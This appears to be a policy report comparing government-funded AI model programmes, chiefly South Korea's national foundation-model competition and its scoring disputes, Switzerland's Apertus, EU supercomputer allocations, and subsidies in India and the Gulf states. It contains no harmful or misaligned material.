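Teams could earn up to 100 points in each round: 40 from benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. In the first round, ten outside experts studied the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 specialist users, including startup founders, tried websites built on the models. LG had the highest score in all three parts and a total of 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

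NC AI finished last and left the competition. The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud for using video and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate neural network that converts images or sound into numbers the language model can process. Teams could use published designs and open-source tools, but they had to train every network from scratch themselves.

Naver replied that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues say the government set the rules on what teams could borrow only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver nevertheless accepted the decision and did not reapply.

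The rule makes sense if the aim is to prove that Korean developers can train every part of a model, but it is stricter than independence from foreign suppliers requires. The encoders came without licence restrictions, and Alibaba could not have withdrawn the copies Naver already had. A deadline for replacing the encoders would have dealt with the problem without losing one of the country's most experienced developers.

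With only three teams left, the ministry held an extra contest for the fourth place. Motif Technologies won, a startup with fewer than 30 people that had split off from Moreh, a Korean AI software company, in February 2025. Its first model trained from scratch, released that June, had just 2.6 billion parameters.

### The four models of the second round

All four teams released open weights in July 2026, and the competition required them to open-source their technical components. The ministry also prohibited outside licensing constraints, so none of the models should carry conditions like those Meta's licence imposes on Latam-GPT. The two startups' models are less than half the size of the other two.

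- **A.X K2**, from SK Telecom, follows the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1. The ministry praised its mathematics and Korean, and its use in large commercial services. SK Telecom's longer-term aim is a model with a trillion parameters.
- **K-EXAONE 2.0** is LG's model. The ministry rated it highly for reliability and risk management. LG built it by "upcycling", according to 정 (2026), in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*. This means enlarging an existing model and training it further, so that the new one starts with what the old one had learned.
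- **Solar Open 2**, from Upstage, stood out for its links with the web portal Daum and with FuriosaAI, a Korean company that designs AI chips.
- **Motif 3** scored 47 on the Intelligence Index. The ministry said this put it tenth in the world and made it the best model from outside the United States and China.

Upcycling makes it harder to say whether a model was trained from scratch, because training starts with weights from an earlier model. K-EXAONE 2.0 meets the ministry's standard only if LG also trained the earlier model from fresh weights. Even then, some of its capabilities came from that earlier training rather than from its last training run.

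### August 2026: the benchmark leader goes out

On August 18 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept the other three. Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung praised Motif's technology but said it had done less well on "usability and applicability" (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

The three parts of the evaluation had kept their weights since January, but their contents had changed. The Intelligence Index now supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The other 15 came from tests by a government body, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), on subjects such as mathematics, safety and Korean. Of the 25 user points, 49 heads of AI startups controlled 15 and 185 members of the public controlled 10. The ministry later published the average and the best score for each part, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported:

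| Part | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| NIA tests | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
| Experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG |
| Startup heads | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| Public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG |

On August 27 it also released the totals. SK Telecom had 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8, according to 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*. Motif missed third place by 3.2 points.

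The ministry's method of converting index scores into points greatly reduced Motif's lead. Motif scored 47.4 on the index, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, and 47.4 percent of 25 points is 11.9. Motif led Upstage by about 10 points on the index, but this lead was worth only 2.5 points in the competition. Kan and colleagues say an index gap of that size has almost always meant a large jump in what a model can do.

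The published figures also show roughly where Motif lost points. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both the experts and the users. The best and worst expert scores were 2.4 points apart, so the experts gave Motif 27.1. Subtracting this and the 11.9 index points from its total leaves 26.8 for the NIA tests and the users together.

| Part | Motif | Average of the three survivors | Difference |
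|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 11.9 | 8.7 | +3.2 |
| Experts | 27.1 | 29.3 | −2.2 |
| NIA tests and users | 26.8 | 31.9 | −5.1 |
| Total | 65.8 | 69.8 | −4.0 |

Most of the 5.1 points in the third row must have come from the users' scores. The NIA scores were so close together that Motif cannot have been more than about 1.4 points behind on them. That leaves at least 3.7 points from the users, which is more than the margin by which Motif missed third place. The experts' scores mattered less, because even with the experts' top mark, Motif would have had 68.2 points and still finished last.

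Ryu said that no single part of the evaluation had been decisive. But Motif would have stayed in the competition if users had liked Motif 3 as much as they liked the average surviving model. Doubling the index's weight would only have brought Motif roughly level with LG.

### Whether the judging was fair

Kan and colleagues call the result "baffling". They object that the user tests were not blind, which may have helped well-known brands, and that outsiders don't know what tasks the users tried. The expert panel judged criteria such as development strategy and "ecosystem impact", on which a telecoms company with millions of customers will usually beat a small startup. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, which would be an odd reason to mark Motif down, because the rules required it to publish that technology.

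In its defence, the ministry says it wanted models people would use. It had raised the points for practical impact in the expert review from 10 to 15, and says the teams agreed to the change and that it announced it beforehand. *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026) also reports that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wondered on August 27 whether an evaluation method drawn up a year and a half earlier still suited the technology.

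Some also suspected Motif of tuning its model to the benchmark tests. Around July, the American data company AfterQuery had approached teams in the competition, offering data and methods that could raise particular benchmark scores. At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis checked for memorised answers and found no evidence of them, so the judges disregarded the issue. According to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, critics replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not its training data. This limits what the check can show, but AfterQuery's offer to several teams is not evidence that Motif accepted it.

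The ministry followed its published rules, but the rules did not fit its goal of reaching 95 percent of the leaders' performance. That goal concerns capability, and Motif was well ahead on the broadest capability test. In July, the ministry had also said it wanted a national model ranked around tenth in the world by the end of the year, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부, 글로벌 최상위 '독자 AI 모델' 승부수…550조 AIDC 투자 뒷받침*. A month later, it eliminated the model it ranked tenth. The columnist Ahn Kwang-seop (안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*) thinks eliminating any of the teams would have caused a dispute, because the government had never decided what kind of project it was running.

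Another weakness of user ratings is that they partly measure the product around a model. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), a round-up of proposals for the third round, a software executive points out that usability also depends on the interface and the tools connected to the model. With some help, a small team can probably improve those much faster than a weaker team can train a better model. The academic Lee Seung-hyun would replace impressions with figures that others can reproduce, such as response times and running costs. He would also cap the Intelligence Index at 20 to 30 percent of the score, because otherwise Korea would be spending public money to raise its models' rank on a foreign leaderboard. The index counted for 25 percent in the second round, which was already within that limit.

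The rankings may also be unstable. LG won the first round by a wide margin but placed third in the next, and only 1.6 points separated the three survivors. New models explain some of the change, but panels of ten experts and 49 startup heads are small for distinguishing between such close competitors.

Motif accepted the result, then lodged an objection nine days later, though it said it would not take part in the third round. The ministry had 15 days to rule on the procedure. In October the competition still had the same three teams.

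### Who paid for Motif 3

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices. They conclude that any major country could afford to train a model close to the best open ones. Their estimate does not include salaries or data.

Motif probably paid little of that $15 million. It had raised only $17 million from investors, and it had 768 Nvidia B200 chips, the same number the ministry was providing to each team in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the state supplied nearly all the computing.

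Motif 3's cost to the state fits the SemiAnalysis figure. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, the ministry values six months' rent of 1,000 chips at about 40 billion won, or $30 million. At that rate, renting 768 chips for four months would cost about $15 million. Motif 3 therefore counts as a national model, even though a private startup designed it.

A government hoping to repeat this should budget more than $15 million. The Korean state paid for several teams to get one like Motif, without knowing which would produce the best model, so the $350 million for the whole competition is a better guide to the cost of finding such a team.

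After finding Motif, the government offered it no special help. Ryu said Motif could apply to other public programmes like anyone else. Kan and colleagues fear that the company may have to leave Korea to find money and chips.

### The 4.7 trillion won frontier project

During the second round, the ministry was already planning a much larger project. Ryu said that global competition had changed after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April. When the ministry asked the companies whether they could catch up if it simply gave each of them more chips, they said the country would have to pool its resources, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

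The result is a project worth 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, gives the breakdown:

- 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 chips of the class of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation
- 800 billion won for high-quality training data, about a trillion tokens
- 25 billion won for recruiting and training researchers

The chip budget is 385 million won (about $285,000) per chip, six to nine times the price implied by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a large cluster. The new chips are more powerful, but the budget presumably also covers other equipment, buildings or several years of running costs. The purchased data is expensive too. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on about ten times as many tokens, so the purchased texts would have to be unusually useful to justify the price.

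Each team in the competition gets about 1,000 chips, so the new project would have ten times as many. Even if each new chip were as powerful as ten H100s, the project would have only about 6 percent of OpenAI's computing capacity. Korean companies plan far bigger data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, but Kan and colleagues expect them to sell much of it to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

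### Shares instead of grants

The ministry first considered giving the frontier project to the two winners of the competition. Bae told parliament in October that handing more than 10,000 chips to a couple of companies would have led to accusations of favouritism. The ministry therefore switched to an open call and decided to buy shares instead of giving grants, as 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, reports. The public will get part of any return on the investment.

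Private investors would have to contribute alongside the state. The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, 5 trillion of it public and 11 trillion private. Park feared that a company of that size would become a privileged monopoly and that the government would pressure businesses to invest. The state-owned Korea Development Bank is to review the investment, and in October the ministry had not decided whether to set up a new company for it. 유 (2026) complained that month in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still did not know how the ministry would choose among them or what they would gain by joining.

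Officials have described the goal in different ways. In September they wanted a model "on par with global frontier models", according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). Stan (2026), in *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B*, reports that President Lee Jae Myung told parliament in November that Korea's model should reach world-leading performance. In an interview reported by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu called competing on equal terms with American companies unrealistic and aimed instead to come close to the best Chinese open models.

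Ryu's target is the most believable, but it is also the hardest to justify at a cost of 16 trillion won, because the best Chinese open models are free to download. The government justifies the cost by calling the model a national security asset. Its case would be stronger if it specified the tasks and how good a model they need.

### The budget passes, and the third round goes on

On December 2, 2026, the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). The parties cut 6.4 trillion won from the spending plans of a new fund financed by chip taxes, but the ministry kept the full 9.4 trillion won it had proposed for AI. Of this, 4.6 trillion won is for the chips, data and researchers needed to start work on a top-ranked Korean model, according to 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The difference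 between this amount and the 4.7 trillion won figure is probably due to rounding, because the items proposed in September add up to 4.675 trillion won.

The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients around February 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Work is due to start in March.

The third round of the original competition is also due to end in February, about two months later than first planned. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage each have about 1,000 B200 chips for it. The ministry has promised a "moving target", with criteria that change as the technology does, because agents, difficult reasoning and coding became much more important during the second round. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reported that in November the ministry was also discussing with the teams whether to hide company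 and model names from the judges. Hiding them would address one of the main complaints about the August result.

It is less clear what the two winners will gain. The original prize was 1,000 chips each throughout 2027, and Ryu says they can still have them. The winners can use the chips to adapt their models for particular industries, or they can apply to join the frontier project, perhaps with some priority. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes the management scholar Lee Seong-yeob, who doubts that Korea needs both programmes. If the frontier project succeeds, he expects companies and public offices to use its model and ignore the others. Bae answers that a factory may need something cheaper, faster or more secure than a giant model. That is often true, but developers can usually make a small specialised model from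 a large one, so this need does not by itself justify continued state funding for separate large models.

Koh Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, says the government should also create demand by becoming the first customer of Korean AI companies and buying their services instead of building its own chatbots (reported in 김 (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). For a startup with no track record, a public contract could be more useful than another batch of chips. But such contracts would also start the protection that Leicht warns about, unless public offices remained free to choose a better foreign model.

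The frontier project will be open to companies outside the final two, including startups, so Naver and Motif could compete for ten times as many chips as they would have received by staying in the competition.

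## Europe: models trained on public supercomputers

European governments mostly support AI models by giving developers time on supercomputers bought for scientific research. The best-documented example is Switzerland's Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in September 2025 with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre.

### How the Swiss team trained Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two dense models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each was trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it in languages other than English.

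The team used Alps, a machine in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Training the larger model took between 2,048 and 4,096 of these chips for several months, or about 6 million chip-hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the estimate for South Korea's A.X K1 and two-thirds of the EU's legal threshold. CSCS provided the time as a research grant, worth about $18 million at the $3 per chip-hour that Latam-GPT's costs imply.

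The team used Mistral's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. It compared four tokenisers on 55 languages and chose the one for which the computation needed to process text varied least between languages. A tokeniser is a fixed list of word pieces and has no trained weights, so Apertus still counts as trained from scratch.

### Which text the team could use

Many websites have a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists the automated programs that may not copy its pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text. The Swiss team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to everything collected since 2013. If a newspaper blocked AI companies in 2024, for example, the team also removed its articles from 2015.

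The rule removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the non-English tokens. The removed text may have been better than average, since publishers with valuable text have the most reason to block AI companies. The rule also has gaps, because the team checked at most two million sites, the ones that contributed the most text, and treated a missing file as permission.

The team also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and internet addresses with markers, and removed the most toxic 5 percent of documents in nine languages. All the code it used had permissive licences.

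A further measure, the "Goldfish" method, is designed to stop the model from reciting its training data. During pretraining, it does not correct the model's predictions for about 2 percent of tokens, so the model never learns a whole passage word for word. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones it skips, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. The team tested the method by planting extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data up to 128 times each, and it still largely prevented the model from repeating them.

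The team published the model's weights, its training code, its tests, copies of the model from different stages of training and the scripts to rebuild the training data. Outsiders can therefore check whether a test question was in that data, which they could not do in the dispute over South Korea's Motif 3. The licence allows commercial use.

### Results against models of its day

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished assistant with OLMo 2, a fully open model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and with two leading open-weight models from 2024. The scores are percentages.

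| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Global-MMLU (the same in many languages) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| HellaSwag, multilingual (common sense) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
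| HumanEval (programming, ten tries) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

Apertus led on common sense across languages but was far behind Llama and Qwen on knowledge, mathematics and programming. It was weak in mathematics and programming partly because the team, unlike most of the other developers, had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Meta's older Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of parameters as Apertus and was trained on about the same number of tokens. Before fine-tuning, it scored 75.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.2 for Apertus, so a shortage of computing power for the final run does not explain the gap in knowledge. Training on so many languages probably lowered Apertus's score on this English test by some points, and the data rules may have lowered it by a few more.

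The team also suspects that the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the weights, was too low for the larger model. It had no time to try other values at full scale. The results fit this explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter model was only slightly better than the small one on many tests and sometimes worse.

One of those tests was the team's own set of questions about Switzerland. Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus answered 62.1 percent correctly and the large one 60.2 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 72.7 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The team had identified Swiss sources that it did not use in pretraining. As with Latam-GPT, local development was not enough to give Apertus better local knowledge than large general models.

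### Apertus 1.5

The universities and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the team continued pretraining the existing models, training the small one on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion. By the usual formula for estimating compute, the large model's extra training took about an eighth as much as its original run.

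The new version accepts images and, experimentally, speech. It can reason step by step before answering and handle about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Public AI, which hosts Apertus for the public, expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years".

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS (2026)). He wants it to be a transparent base that organisations can build on, as the canton of Ticino has done for translation. By September 2026 the models had been downloaded more than four million times, but *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim (2026)) reported that weaknesses on key tasks still made them less competitive.

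### How the EU awards computing time

The EU and participating countries fund a network of supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Two competitions have offered AI developers time on these machines.

The first, the Large AI Grand Challenge, drew 94 proposals. In June 2024, the European Commission chose four small companies, which Slator lists as Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain. They shared €1 million and 8 million chip-hours on two machines, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, according to LUMI. An equal split would have given each company 2 million chip-hours, a third of what the larger Apertus model needed. The companies had 12 months to use their chip-hours. They then had to either release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so a winner could meet the conditions without releasing a model.

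Lingua Custodia, since renamed Dragon LLM, later used Leonardo and JUPITER, a newer German supercomputer, to develop a new model design for long texts and complex reasoning. The design is meant to reduce energy use and running costs (European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*).

The second competition had a much larger goal. In February 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) and the Commission invited proposals for a frontier model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The winner, announced on June 19, was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn (formerly iGenius). According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be open source, cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

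Domyn's partners include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. In October, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) reported that the model would have about 500 billion parameters and was due in 2027.

The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, according to Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. If the whole network is equivalent to 40,000 of the chips in Alps, the full prize would give the consortium 1,000 of them for the year, or nearly 9 million chip-hours. At the speed the Apertus team achieved, that is about 10^25 FLOP, or about five times the estimated training compute of A.X K1, a model about the size planned for EUROPA. The prize could therefore support a serious training run, but every experiment would use up part of it.

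EUROPA would still not be near the frontier. At 500 billion parameters, it would be less than a fifth the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, though size is only a rough guide to quality.

Domyn (2026) says its consortium was the competition's only winner. Choosing one winner means the chips don't have to be split among several teams, as they were in South Korea, but it leaves the Commission without a rival model to compare EUROPA with.

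Domyn had already developed models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters. On October 20 it released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. By the usual formula, training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a small fraction of what EUROPA will need. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says Europe needs more investment and must persuade its companies to use European models.

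Another EU-level project, OpenEuroLLM, has trained Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters, and has worked on one with 32 billion. The project promises to publish its weights, data, documentation and code. Its staff work on supercomputers in several countries.

Europe is adding larger supercomputers slowly. Stanciuc reported the order for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer planned for Finland, only in August 2026, a month after the EU invited bids for its gigafactories.

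### Smaller national models

Several European countries have trained their own models from scratch. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built Salamandra as part of Spain's national ALIA programme, which has also released a 40-billion-parameter model. A German research consortium that included Fraunhofer built Teuken, and Sapienza University in Rome built Minerva. Salamandra, Teuken and Minerva have public weights, so the Apertus team could test their 7-billion-parameter versions. The team also tested EuroLLM, a joint European model that Unbabel helped build.

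| Model | MMLU | Global-MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 55.7 | 62.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 58.4 | 52.0 | 62.9 |
| Salamandra 7B (Spain) | 52.4 | 43.1 | 22.7 |
| Teuken 7B (Germany) | 49.0 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Minerva 7B (Italy) | 30.7 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 57.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 79.1 | 64.0 | 89.5 |

EuroLLM did better than all three single-country models on every test, which is some evidence for building models jointly, though EuroLLM is also slightly larger. None of these tests measures how well a model writes Catalan or Italian, so Salamandra and Minerva may be more useful in their own languages than the table suggests. Neither is a good choice for a school or ministry that needs help with mathematics.

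The projects also share data and member institutions. Apertus was trained partly on instruction examples published by the EuroLLM team, and one of the Fraunhofer institutes behind Teuken is now part of EUROPA.

### Mistral as a private comparison

Mistral used Leonardo when developing its first model in 2023, and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has bought shares in the company. But Mistral trained its latest large model, Mistral Large 4, in its own data centres. The model has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and covers more than 160 languages. Training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

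Mistral used about 5.8 million chip-hours, almost the same as the larger Apertus model. Its chips were a generation newer and did more computation per hour. A mixture-of-experts design also let it train a much larger model with the same amount of computation. The Swiss team had looked into this design but considered it too risky when training began.

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and spent the next three weeks on more reinforcement learning. According to Mistral, this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks done through typed commands, from 28 to 41 percent. Stanciuc (2026) reported on October 29, in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, that the company had then published the improved weights.

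Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its lead is narrow. Large 4 scored 19.7 percent on one private coding test, against 19.3 for a DeepSeek model, and tied with GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai on a broader coding index. Mistral also says that the model leads in defensive security, but two other models scored higher in Mistral's own chart. In blind comparisons of code, reviewers preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 in 78 percent of cases.

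Large 4 still shows that a European developer can match the best Chinese open models in at least one valuable field, which no European public project has come close to doing.

### What public research computing allows and limits

A public supercomputer lets a team train a large model without investors or customers. This makes it easier to publish everything and to include languages that will never be profitable to support. But these machines usually run many shorter jobs for different users, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for months.

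Early training runs slowed down unpredictably because of overloaded storage and a fault in Nvidia's software, and another fault crashed parts of the machine. CSCS engineers fixed these problems and set aside chips for the project, with spares in case some failed. They also raised the limit on a single job to 48 hours. Each job saved the model before it ended, and the next job in the queue continued training it.

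Even with this help, much of the machine's time was unproductive. At the top speed the team measured, 4,096 chips would process 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days, but the team's realistic estimate is 90 days. A project without reserved chips would take even longer, because it might have to wait in the queue after every interruption.

Very large models are also difficult to train because developers have to split them across many chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network can leave the chips idle. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how developers adapted their software to pretrain a model of about a trillion parameters on shared European machines, which people had considered unfeasible. EUROPA's planned size is therefore technically realistic.

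Fixed allocations of computing time are harder to overcome. Mistral could keep training Large 4 after the preview because it controlled the chips. A team that has used up its year of computing time must apply for more, even if a few more weeks would greatly improve its model.

Public teams also have few users to learn from. In September 2026 the Apertus researchers began to address this through an agreement with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo. The researchers will receive feedback that Lumo's users choose to share, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

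Pay is another obstacle, because no university can match the $5–8 million a year that Leicht thinks a senior frontier researcher would cost. Apertus had a core team of 17, all at the two universities, and many of them now have experience that private developers want. If Switzerland wants the same people to train the next model, it will need to keep offering them a large supercomputer and the freedom to publish.

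## India, the Gulf states, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom: state backing for companies and institutes

European public projects get most of their support as time on research supercomputers. India instead subsidises the chips that companies rent, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia run institutes and own developers, and Canada is buying shares. Japan is moving from small subsidies to backing one large company, and Britain is trying several methods at once. The form of support largely determines who decides whether to publish a model's weights, who loses money if the model fails and what the public gets if it succeeds.

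### India pays part of the chip bill

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees, or $1.14 billion, according to Singh and Sengupta. It pays for models, data collections, training courses and, above all, computing. Private cloud companies own most of the chips. Approved users rent them, and the government covers up to 40 percent of the price.

In April 2025 the mission picked Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, to build a large Indian model and allotted it 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, three times what it took to train the larger Apertus model in Switzerland. Sarvam presented the two resulting models, trained from scratch with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, showed Param2, which has 17 billion parameters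 and covers India's 22 official languages.

Sarvam's larger model is a mixture of experts with about 10 billion active parameters, trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly a third of the estimate for South Korea's A.X K1. A run of that size would take well under a million chip-hours at the speed the Apertus team achieved. The allocation therefore left plenty of chip time for the smaller model, reinforcement learning and failed experiments.

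CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country. Four of them are infrastructure programmes added in the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI computing clusters. Some Indian states, such as Tamil Nadu and Odisha, have started their own projects. India is also one of the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data.

Singh and Sengupta were less impressed with the models. Writing three months before the summit, they found that India had a foothold in data and computing but weak control over models. Their argument rests on a formula for "model autonomy", M, which runs from 0 to 1:

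M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}

Here x is spending on models and a is how well the country turns that spending into results. D and C are its capacities in data and computing, also from 0 to 1, and θ sets how much the two help when a country has both. Suppose θ is 0.4 and D and C are both 0.5. Data and computing then add 0.1 to M. Raising only computing to 1 doubles this to 0.2, but raising both to 0.75 gives 0.225. Singh and Sengupta therefore advise India to pay for data and computing together.

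The advice is sensible, but the formula adds little evidence for it, because nobody has measured θ or the other values. The formula also implies, oddly, that a country with data and chips gets some control over models even if it never trains one, and that a country with no data can reach nearly full control by spending enough on models.

Their other criticism, which matters more in practice, is that India has no coordinated plan for ModelOps, the work of updating, correcting and monitoring a model once people are using it. Chip subsidies usually end once the model is trained. If Parliament changes the tax code a year later, Sarvam must decide whether to pay for an update itself, and the ministry that subsidised the first version may have no say.

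### Abu Dhabi's institutes

The United Arab Emirates has two families of publicly funded models, made by two institutions. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, trains the Falcon models from scratch. The largest, Falcon 180B, was released in September 2023 after training on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for A.X K1, which was released more than two years later. The institute then turned to smaller models, such as Falcon-H1 from 2025, which has up to 34 billion parameters.

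Falcon also shows that a state can quickly change the release terms of a model it owns, because it does not have to persuade investors first, as a private developer would. The institute published Falcon 40B in May 2023 under a licence that charged successful commercial users royalties. Within days it dropped the royalties and adopted a standard open licence.

The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and are unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. K2 Think, released in September 2025, had 32 billion parameters and was adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The university said it rivalled much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that some of the mathematics and programming questions used to test it were also in its training data, so the published scores were too high.

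The university then replaced the Chinese base with K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it trained from scratch and released in December 2025. The next version of K2 Think is built on K2-V2. The change matters more in Abu Dhabi than it would in most places because the Emirates' supply of American chips depends partly on limiting ties with China. Starting with the Chinese base was cheap, and it let the team learn to train a reasoning model before paying to train its own base. CNAS still lists the Emirates among five countries with a government-backed project that uses Qwen.

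The Emirati government owns its models but still depends on American companies in its daily work. CNAS records a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" for Abu Dhabi's public offices, which runs on Oracle's cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Deloitte, another American partner, is deploying the system. The cost is as much as $885,000 per chip, about three times the per-chip figure in South Korea's 2027 budget, so most of the money presumably goes on software, services and running costs.

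### Saudi Arabia's state-owned developer

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM models for Arabic began at the state data and AI authority. In 2024 its researchers described versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all built on Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2's tokeniser split Arabic into very small pieces, so the researchers added Arabic word pieces to it and continued pretraining on a mixture of Arabic and English. Including English let the models learn Arabic without losing much of what they had already learned. Chile's CENIA tried the same fix with Latam-GPT, with less success.

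The authority also trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch, on 4 trillion tokens of English followed by 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English. Even this model learned mostly from English, since training from scratch does not increase the amount of digitised Arabic text available.

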